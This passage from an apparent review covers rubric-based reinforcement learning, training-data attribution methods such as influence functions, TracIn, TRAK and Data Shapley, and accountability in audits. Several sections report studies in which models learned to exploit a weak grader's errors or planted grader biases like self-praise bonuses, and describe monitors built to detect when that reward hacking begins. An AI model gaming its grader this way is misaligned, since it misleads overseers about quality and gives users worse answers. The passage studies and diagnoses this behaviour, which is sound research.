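| What the grader received besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
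| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than machine-written ones based on reference answers, although physicians had also written the rubrics used in the test. The 1.1-point difference could easily be chance. The reference answers seem to have mattered more, since rubrics written without them led to a score nearly four points lower. Part of the machine's apparent contribution therefore came from whoever wrote or approved the reference answers.

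The experiment provides little evidence about rubric gaps, because the test also used rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, was the grader in training and also scored the finished models in the paper's main comparison. A model that learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in training could therefore have benefited from them in the test as well.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of machine-written rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the labels marking some criteria as more important than others raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls changed nothing. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes will matter. If so, people could contribute most by writing the pitfalls, but the experiment didn't include any human-written ones.

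The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Zhao and colleagues used human-curated and machine-written rubrics as feedback for six models that revised their own texts, but none of these models trained on the rubrics. Rubrics written by the model Kimi K2 did better than human-curated ones with three DeepSeek models, for instance 0.855 against 0.824 with DeepSeek-V3.1, while human-curated rubrics did best with LongCat-Flash-Chat.

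Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of having a machine write the rubrics used in training. In the first, it wrote the whole rubric in a single call. In the second, it listed 15 to 20 candidate criteria, merged them into 5 to 8, and then described what each score meant. The final models scored 0.766 with the first method and 0.863 with the second, but the same gap of 0.097 was already there before reinforcement learning began. The second method's advantage must therefore have come from the example texts its rubrics had helped to select, or from the rubrics the models received with each request, and not from better rewards.

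In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written rubrics with rubrics revised by people, using 200 tasks for AI agents that use tools such as file systems and web searches. The revised rubrics were stricter than the machine-written ones, which tended to be too permissive or vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the revised ones, with scores that differed by about 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote its rubrics five times, the scores varied by a similar amount, 0.120. Loye and colleagues compared only the scores, so it is unknown whether a model trained on the stricter rubrics would behave better.

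These studies give little reason to judge a rubric by whether a person or a model wrote it. Its quality seems to depend more on what the author had to work with, such as a reference answer or a careful procedure.

### When the model is at fault

A low score can also mean that the model can't do the task. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training in medicine with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the same weak grader and rubrics. The larger models earned higher rewards from the panel, so some of the small model's failures came from its limited ability. But the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes, so using a more capable model didn't fix the problem with the grader.

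Another test is to give the model the rubric. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model about 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. The model may have known the material and left it out, or it may have copied facts from the rubric, which is a form of leakage. About half of the weight belonged to criteria that state a specific fact, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A fairer version would name the topic but leave out the fact ("explains why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy"). If the model then gives the right explanation, it had the knowledge and needed only the reminder.

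### Remedies and how well they worked

Replacing the grader has the clearest effect. In medicine, the strong grader kept exploitation at 15% to 21% and reduced the decline in overall quality, as scored by judges without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95. Giving the grader examples helps a little. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers that teachers had already marked. Including five marked answers in the prompt raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%.

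Some criteria can be checked without a language model. Loye and colleagues used ordinary code to check every criterion except whether the agent had refused. For example, the code could confirm that the agent had called a required tool. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the score for ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. The researchers still had to penalize answers with no written reasoning, because a model could skip the reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

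At each training step, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped a share of the criteria in every rubric. They dropped the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that the rewards stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and measured the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, and so did a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ.

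Stopping the ordinary runs earlier would have worked better than dropout. Before they declined, they peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, above the late averages with dropout. Dropout is mainly useful to someone who can't tell when to stop, and the self-internalization gap may also be a way to decide that. Across the three model sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training grader's score peaked.

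A diagnosis is easier to check when the true cause is known in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the normal reward whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, and recorded the reward without the bonus separately. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On HealthBench it scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus.

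The model began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On health prompts, it began to exploit a bonus for words of blessing around step 68, but one for self-praise only around step 460. It exploited biases sooner when they favoured features that already tended to appear in good answers. In the two settings without exploitation, the model may have used the rewarded feature too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus. Whether a flaw in a grader causes harm can therefore depend on the model being trained.

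Investigators can test their methods by planting biases. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without access to the planted bonus. Over the six runs, its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation completely in three runs.

These remedies change the grader or the length of training, so none of them can add a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific failures, changing the weights, or updating rubrics during training, but tested none of these. A new criterion also needs a grader that can apply it. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge the length of 100 chatbot answers, it recognised only 14% of those that were too long. Adding "is not too long" to a rubric might therefore replace a gap in the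 rubric with an error by the grader.

### From symptom to likely source

| What the investigator observes | Likely source | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score rises while stronger graders' scores on the same rubric stay flat or fall | The grader | Read the newly credited criteria that the stronger graders reject |
| Scores rise with every grader that uses the rubric, but judges without it prefer the earlier model | A gap in the rubric, or a bias shared by the judges | Have experts compare answers blind, then look for a criterion that covers their complaints |
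| Strong graders disagree with each other about the same criterion | Vague or compound wording | Have two experts apply it separately, then split or rewrite it |
| Answers that experts consider good keep failing one criterion | A wrong fact or a reversed sign in the rubric | Check the criterion as one would check an answer key |
| Experts, graders and rubric-free judges all agree that the answers are poor | The model | Train a larger model with the same rubric and grader |
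| The model meets a criterion only when it receives the rubric | Unused knowledge, or leakage from the criterion's wording | Name the topic without stating the fact, and test again |
| Random rewards produce much of the same gain | An ability or habit the model already had | Test the untrained model with several prompts |

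## Tracing behaviour to training examples and their labels

The tests so far replace a whole part of a system, such as its grader or all of its labels. Repairing a model often requires knowing which of many thousands of training examples led to a particular mistake. Data attribution scores each example by its effect on a chosen behaviour.

Retraining a model without an example measures that example's effect exactly. Suppose a simple model has seen the labels 2, 4 and 9 and predicts their mean, 5. Deleting the 9 lowers the prediction to 3. If the 9 should have been a 6, correcting it lowers the prediction to 4. The whole example therefore raised the prediction by 2, and the error in its label accounts for 1 of that. Most attribution methods estimate the effect of the whole example, but finding out what a labeller's mistake did requires the effect of the error alone.

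Retraining a model without each example in turn is slow. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) needed only 17 seconds on one processor to train a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images. Even at that speed, leaving out each image once would take about ten days. Chance differences between runs can also hide the effect of one image, so each deletion needs several repeats. This is infeasible for a large language model, so the other methods avoid it.

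### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics that needs only one trained model. The derivation has five steps:

1. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, *R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). Here *n* is the number of examples, *z*ᵢ is one example with its label, and the loss *L* is larger the worse the model does on it. Call the best parameters θ̂.
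2. Give one example *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). The best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
3. At any minimum the slope is zero, so ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0. The gradient, ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter.
4. For a small shift, ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) is about ∇*R*(θ̂) + *H*Δ. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Since θ̂ was a minimum, ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero. The second term is about ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
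5. This leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), where *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of *H*.

Deleting an example removes its weight of 1/*n*, so ε is −1/*n* and the parameters move by (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). The effect on a test case is the dot product of this shift and the test case's gradient. A positive result means deleting the example would raise the loss on the test case.

In the small example, let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient for the label 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and *H* is 1. The formula predicts that deleting the 9 shifts the prediction by −4/3, to 3.67. The true answer is 3, and the estimated shift is too small because deleting one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the error would be 0.1% of the true shift.

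Estimating the effect of a label requires one more term. Replacing *z* with a corrected version *z*′ shifts the parameters by about −(1/*n*)*H*⁻¹[∇*L*(*z*′, θ̂) − ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)]. Correcting the label from 9 to 6 gives a shift of −(1/3)[−1 − (−4)] = −1, so the new estimate is exactly 4. Here the estimate is more accurate for the label than for the whole example, because changing a label does not change *H*.

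For a model with a million parameters, *H* would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang found ways to use *H* without writing it out, and work on language models often uses EK-FAC, which approximates it layer by layer. More seriously, the derivation assumes that the model has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which large networks rarely do. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a network that had not finished training. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each deletion they continued training the existing model instead of starting again.

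### Following the training path

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which scores a training example by adding up how much the loss on a test case fell at each step that used the example. It does not estimate what would happen without the example. If training uses one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss.

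The difference matters even with three labels. Suppose the model's prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each label it trains on, and the true value for the test case is 3. The loss starts at 4.5. If the model trains on the 9 first, its prediction moves to 4.5, the loss falls to 1.125, and the 9 gets a score of 3.375. If it trains on the 9 last, its prediction moves from 2.5 to 5.75, the loss rises, and the 9 gets a score of −3.66.

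A positive score doesn't show that the model needed the example. When the model trains on the 9, then the 2, then the 4, it ends at 3.625. Without the 9, it would have ended at 2.5, which is closer to 3.

Recording every step is impractical, so the usable version works from saved checkpoints:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ η∇*L*(*z*, θ) · ∇*L*(*z*′, θ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score is positive when a training step on *z* would also reduce the loss on *z*′. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. TracIn has an advantage over deleting examples one at a time because it can credit both of two near-copies, whereas deleting either one might change nothing.

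### Learning from many retrained models

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded how confidently each one classified a given test image. They then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, that predicts this confidence by adding up a weight for every training image in the half. A training image's weight is its attribution score. For classifiers trained on new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual confidence was above 0.99.

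Datamodels also show that, for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier misclassify the image, and so was changing the labels of just 35. Mislabelling a training image removes its support for the right answer, as deletion does, and also adds support for a wrong one.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gets similar scores from a handful of trained models. It approximates the network by a simpler model that is linear in the network's gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a known formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In the paper's tests, it was as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these approximations can make TRAK rank examples in the wrong order, but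 that it still separates those with a large influence from those with a small one. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't establish whether this holds for large networks.

Data Shapley applies the division of credit used earlier for labels and reasoner to individual examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, define an example's value by how much it improves performance when added to other examples, averaged over every possible set of those others:

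φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / (number of sets as large as *S*)

*V* is the performance of a model trained on a set, and the sum runs over every set *S* that lacks example *i*. Suppose either of two identical examples raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and having both adds nothing more. Deleting one leaves accuracy at 90%, so leave-one-out gives each example a score of zero, while Data Shapley gives each 20 points.

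The number of possible sets of training examples doubles with each extra example, so Ghorbani and Zou add examples in random orders and average the gains in performance. They stop early in each order, once further examples hardly change the result. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out that the values hold only for one fixed dataset. A label worth little because ten others duplicate it would be worth a lot in a smaller collection without the duplicates.

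### Finding wrong labels

A wrong label usually conflicts with the rest of the data, so the model fits it only by adjusting to that example specifically. The example then has a large influence on its own loss, and sorting the examples by this self-influence should bring those with wrong labels to the top.

Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They flipped 10% of the labels at random, ranked the emails and simulated a person checking them from the top. Over 40 repeats, checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.

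Garima and colleagues ran a harder test, changing 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. This lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracIn put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking. A person checking those 10,000 images would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in 10,000 images chosen at random. The first fifth of the rankings from influence functions and another method contained fewer than half of the errors.

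High influence doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang then removed 20 children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. All four had correct labels, so relabelling them would have made the data worse. The remedy was to put back the missing children.

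The ranking can also miss consistent mistakes. If labellers misunderstood a category, many similar examples share the error and support each other, so none of them stands out.

### Misleading preference judgments

The same mathematics applies to preference labels. Suppose a preference model has learned to favour flattery. For each training pair, the model assigns a probability *p* that the answer the labeller chose is the better one, and its loss is −log *p*. The label's pull on the gap between the two answers' scores is 1 − *p*. Reversing the label changes the pull by exactly 1, whatever *p* is.

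| Probability the model gives to the labeller's choice | Change in pull from deleting the pair | Change in pull from reversing the label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 |

If the model has already learned a mistaken judgment, deleting the training pair that contains it has little effect, while reversing the pair has ten times as much. An investigator who ranks pairs by the effect of deleting them will therefore tend to miss the mistakes the model has learned best.

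A search for misleading judgments could go as follows:

1. Collect new pairs in which experts prefer the accurate answer and the model prefers the flattering one.
2. Estimate how reversing each training label would change the model's loss on those pairs.
3. Mix the top-ranked training pairs with random ones, and have reviewers judge them without seeing the original choice.
4. Retrain with the corrected labels, and separately with the same number of random pairs relabelled by the same reviewers.

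The review in the third step is essential because an influential judgment may be a minority view and not a mistake.

### Three ways to test the scores

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether attribution scores predict the results of retraining. An investigator draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases.

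Suppose three examples have scores of 3, 1 and −2. The three possible pairs have predicted outputs of 4, 1 and −1. If the actual outputs are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the method ranked the top pair correctly and swapped the other two, for an LDS of 0.5. In practice, the test requires training 100 to 500 models. The test measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing a random part of the data, so a method could score well and still pick the wrong ten examples to delete.

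A second test is to plant facts in the training data and check whether the attribution method finds their sources. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from documents the researchers had written. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were the right ones. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search, which doesn't use the model, did well throughout, but it had the advantage that each invented function had a unique name.

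Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training loss, which multiplies each word's gradient by one minus the probability the model gave that word. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the crucial word a probability of 99%, that word's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the gradients of uninformative words outweigh it. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

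The third test is to remove the top-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing random ones. This test is the most relevant to someone repairing a model.

### Where methods that follow the path go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* why trajectory-based methods mispredict the effect of leaving an example out of a training step. Most of these methods assume the simplest training rule, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. But nearly all modern models are trained with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and scales each parameter's step separately.

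Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation with actual results in all four settings tested. For GPT-2 at a medium learning rate, it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. The correction did not remove a second error, which comes from treating the effect of each training step as linear and grows with the step size and the number of steps that follow. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Scores are therefore least reliable for examples from early in a long run with large steps. Rounding and other hardware noise were a third source of error, but a small one.

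Computing requirements are less of an obstacle than they were. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four processors. However, its speed test scored only 512 short training texts, and computing a score for such a model does not show whether the score is right.

### What happened when researchers removed the data

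In their July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested attribution by removing training documents. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents for each behaviour with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

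For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked documents worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the documents that ranked highest for it reduced refusals, and adding them to a training set of only coding problems brought refusals back.

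The methods did work when the researchers knew which data was bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove:

| How Rosser and Lee chose the documents | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
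| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence scores (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model read each document | 5,837 | 0% |

Having a language model read the documents worked better than every method that used the trained model's internals. The influence scores found more of the bad documents than activation similarity did, but removing the documents they flagged helped less. How well a method finds known sources is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it can change behaviour, though differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

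Removing whole documents may also be too coarse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic language in a small model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while suppressing about 2% of tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

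When removing training examples has little effect, the influence scores may have picked the wrong examples, or removal may be a weak intervention. To separate these explanations, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked training examples by influence and took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then changed these same examples in three ways, by deleting them, doubling their weight, or replacing the answers while keeping the questions.

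The main behaviour studied was whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. In four language models, deleting selected training examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers in those examples had large effects in the intended direction, larger than replacing the answers in random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, which scored 84.1% on the HarmBench safety test before any intervention:

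| What Luo and colleagues did to 2.5% of the examples | Those the scores ranked most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Doubled their weight | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrote the answers to refuse | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrote the answers to comply | 41.6% | 63.1% |

The first two rows contradict the scores. Deleting the examples scored as helpful did less harm than deleting random ones, and giving them more weight lowered the test score. The last row shows that the scores still identified examples where changing the answer has a large effect. The advantage over random examples varied from test to test. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random answers to comply lowered the test score from 79.2% to 34.6%, nearly as far as rewriting the selected ones, which lowered it to 33.4%.

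Rewriting measures what a new label in that place can do, so the rewriting result does not show that the original answers caused the refusals. Deletion comes closer to measuring the old example's effect, which was very small. Similarly, in the example with the mean, changing the 9 to 100 moves the prediction a long way, but so does changing the 2 or the 4 to 100.

Rewriting doesn't always work either. Rosser and Lee stripped bold type from their training documents, but the model used bold as often as before. An informal attempt to repeat this found that stripping bold did help when applied to the right part of the data, so the result is unsettled.

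### When the model writes its own training answers

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself, so leaving one out would change the answers it writes and trains on later. "Training without this example" therefore has no fixed meaning, and attribution is most meaningful within a single round of training, before the model writes its next answers.

The distinction between an example and its label also applies when the label is a reward, but one reward can affect several answers. Under GRPO, the method described earlier, an answer's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first is a grading mistake. The second answer, which is correct, has an advantage of 1. Deleting the first answer raises this to 1.41, and correcting its reward raises it to 1.73. The correction also changes the first answer's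 advantage from 1 to −0.58, so training now discourages that answer.

In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) adapted TracIn to this setting. At each round, they computed the direction of parameter change that would make a set of human-preferred solutions more likely. They scored each of the model's own answers by whether training on it would push the parameters in that direction, then dropped answers with negative scores and gave more weight to answers with high scores.

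On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, this raised exact-match accuracy by 5.7 to 12.6 points over ordinary training in five models. Pass@*k*, which measures success within several attempts, rose by only 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the gain was in reliability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering, because the human solutions gave the filtered runs information that the ordinary runs lacked at that stage.

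If a preference model supplies the rewards, a human judgment affects the final model indirectly, by changing the preference model and therefore the rewards for thousands of answers that the labeller never saw. An investigator can correct a group of suspect judgments, retrain only the preference model, and use it to rescore a saved set of answers. If hardly any rewards change, those judgments are unlikely to explain the final model's behaviour. If many rewards change, the investigator can find out how much this affects behaviour only by running reinforcement learning again.

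### What outsiders can do

Most of these methods need both the model's weights and its training data, and companies rarely release either. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider can trace behaviour to training examples without the weights, by training a stand-in model on the same data and computing attribution scores from it.

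This worked fairly well when the stand-in belonged to the same family of architectures as the target, even if its size differed. It failed with a different architecture, even when the outsider could query the target and train the stand-in to imitate its outputs. Scores from an untrained network were also informative. This means attribution can take less computation, but it also suggests that the scores partly reflect resemblance between examples rather than anything the model learned.

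Zhang and colleagues assumed that the outsider has all the training data. They note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. An outsider can learn from a summary that a model was trained on medical forums, but can't use it to score individual training examples.

An outsider without access to a model's weights or training data can still show that the model probably saw a text, as Wu and colleagues did when they had Qwen complete test questions. They can also train an open model with and without some suspect data to see what the data could do to a model of that kind. Neither method shows that the text caused a particular behaviour in the company's model.

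### When no single example is decisive

The main objection to tracing a competence to its training examples is that a general skill may rest on so many of them that none is decisive. Suppose a model can learn a rule from any three of ten examples. Deleting any one changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, and the scores add up to zero even though deleting eight examples removes the skill. Data Shapley would give each example a tenth of the credit, which is fair but doesn't predict the effect of deleting any one of them.

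This objection is much stronger against claims about individual examples than against claims about groups. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject, these models remained noticeably worse at it than models pretrained without the filter. Removing a whole subject had this effect, but removing a tenth of the fine-tuning documents in Rosser and Lee's experiments usually had no comparable effect.

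Individual answers are also easier to trace than skills. Researchers could use the datamodels to find fewer than 200 training images that kept a classifier right about one photograph, but a different photograph would depend on a different set. A list of the examples that influenced one answer is therefore weak evidence of where the ability to answer such questions came from. Matlin and colleagues add that examples that helped form an ability may be useless for improving it later, because the model has already learned what it can from them.

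Investigators should test groups of examples directly, because the sum of the individual scores can be badly wrong, as it is with the ten examples. To find out what human labels contributed to a skill, an investigator can choose groups before looking at any results, for instance by labeller, source or category. For each group, the investigator should retrain the model once without the examples and once with the same examples labelled by someone else. Comparing the original model with the first retrained model measures what the examples contributed, and comparing it with the second measures the effect of those particular labels.

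When even large removals have no effect, many of the remaining examples may each contribute a little to the behaviour, or the model may have had it before this stage of training. Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours they studied, which fits either explanation. They also repeated two of the removals on an earlier version of OLMo 3, from before mid-training, a stage that already includes conversations with an assistant. Removal worked somewhat better on that version, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid. This suggests that part of the behaviour came from mid-training rather than from the dataset they had been searching.

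## Assigning responsibility in an audit

An auditor who traces a failure to certain labels has found part of its cause. But the people who wrote those labels may have had no way to prevent it, and someone else may be responsible for explaining the failure, repairing the system or paying for the harm.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A patient writes about tightness in the chest, the model marks the message as routine, and nobody reads it until the next day. Annotators had labelled similar messages as routine in the training data because their instructions defined "urgent" as severe pain. Their labels helped cause the failure. The developer who wrote the instructions could have prevented it, and perhaps so could a nurse who had noticed earlier misses. The hospital has to answer to the patient no matter who made the mistake.

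### Why nobody seems to be responsible

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Developers can dismiss a failure as the kind of bug all software has, or blame the computer. Companies can own software without accepting liability for it. The fourth, the problem of "many hands", is the most relevant to labels. So many people contribute to the outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

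Swap tests can measure contributions, but assigning responsibility can still be difficult. If two annotators made the same mistake, each may be right to say that correcting only their own labels would change nothing. Even a good measurement may produce a long list of small causes, which is a poor basis for blaming anyone. The law therefore often decides in advance that one party, such as the manufacturer, is responsible for the whole product.

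Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. Responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, and is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she or he misses an important meeting. The lift's software had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and Matthias thinks the manufacturer can't justly be blamed for that particular delay.

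He makes an exception for expert systems, whose facts and rules anyone can inspect and correct. By his argument, IBP's builders would be responsible for its mistakes in a way that a neural network's trainers are not.

One reply is that other kinds of control count besides control over a single output. Matthias also describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. They couldn't predict which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they chose the balance of errors and can explain that choice. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

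Another reply concerns Matthias's premise that the machine learns while it operates. Many current models stay fixed between updates, so their developers can test a version before release and withdraw it afterwards. A responsibility gap can remain when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and someone still gets hurt. But Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and here there can be legal responsibility without moral responsibility, because an insurer or a manufacturer can compensate the victim even if nobody deserves blame.

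The opposite danger is blaming whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

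Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. This idea could excuse a careless operator who had good information and enough time, so an auditor has to check what the person could see, how long they had and whether they had the authority to act. A worker who confirms several hundred of a model's proposed labels an hour is a likely crumple zone, but a specialist who can reject a batch and chose not to look at it is not.

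| Who | How they may cause a failure | What they can usually prevent | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label writers | Misreading an example or an instruction | Careless mistakes; unclear instructions, if somebody takes their questions | The care they took, but not the choice of categories |
| Rubric authors | Omitting a criterion, or stating a wrong fact | Errors in their own criteria | Accuracy within their expertise |
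| Annotation firms | Hiring unqualified people or rewarding speed | Poor staffing and unreported disagreement | What they told the developer about the workers and the checks |
| Developers | Writing bad instructions, choosing a weak grader or releasing too early | Most failures that testing could reveal | The finished system, including parts they bought |
| Deployers | Using the system for something it wasn't built for | Failures that local tests or a proper human review would catch | The decision to use it, and how |

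### Records before tests

Auditors should ask for records first, because the records determine which tests make sense and because people may lose or change them once a dispute begins.

1. **Label instructions**, in every version, with dates and the questions annotators asked about them. If annotators asked about chest symptoms before release, the developer had a chance to prevent the failure.
2. **Annotator qualifications**, with the time spent per item, the basis of pay, and whether a model proposed the labels.
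3. **Disagreement rates** for each category, calculated from the individual labels before anyone settled the differences. If two annotators agree on 97% of 950 ordinary messages but only 60% of 50 about chest tightness, their overall agreement is still 95%.
4. **Rubric versions**, with the authors and weights, and who approved each change.
5. **Grader identity**, including the model version and the exact instructions it received.
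6. **Training changes** since the last acceptable version, including new reward signals and their relative weights.
7. **Release records** that name who approved the launch and what warnings they had seen.

If a record is missing, the report should list its absence as a finding and state which conclusions can't be drawn without it. The auditor shouldn't assume the missing record would have been damning.

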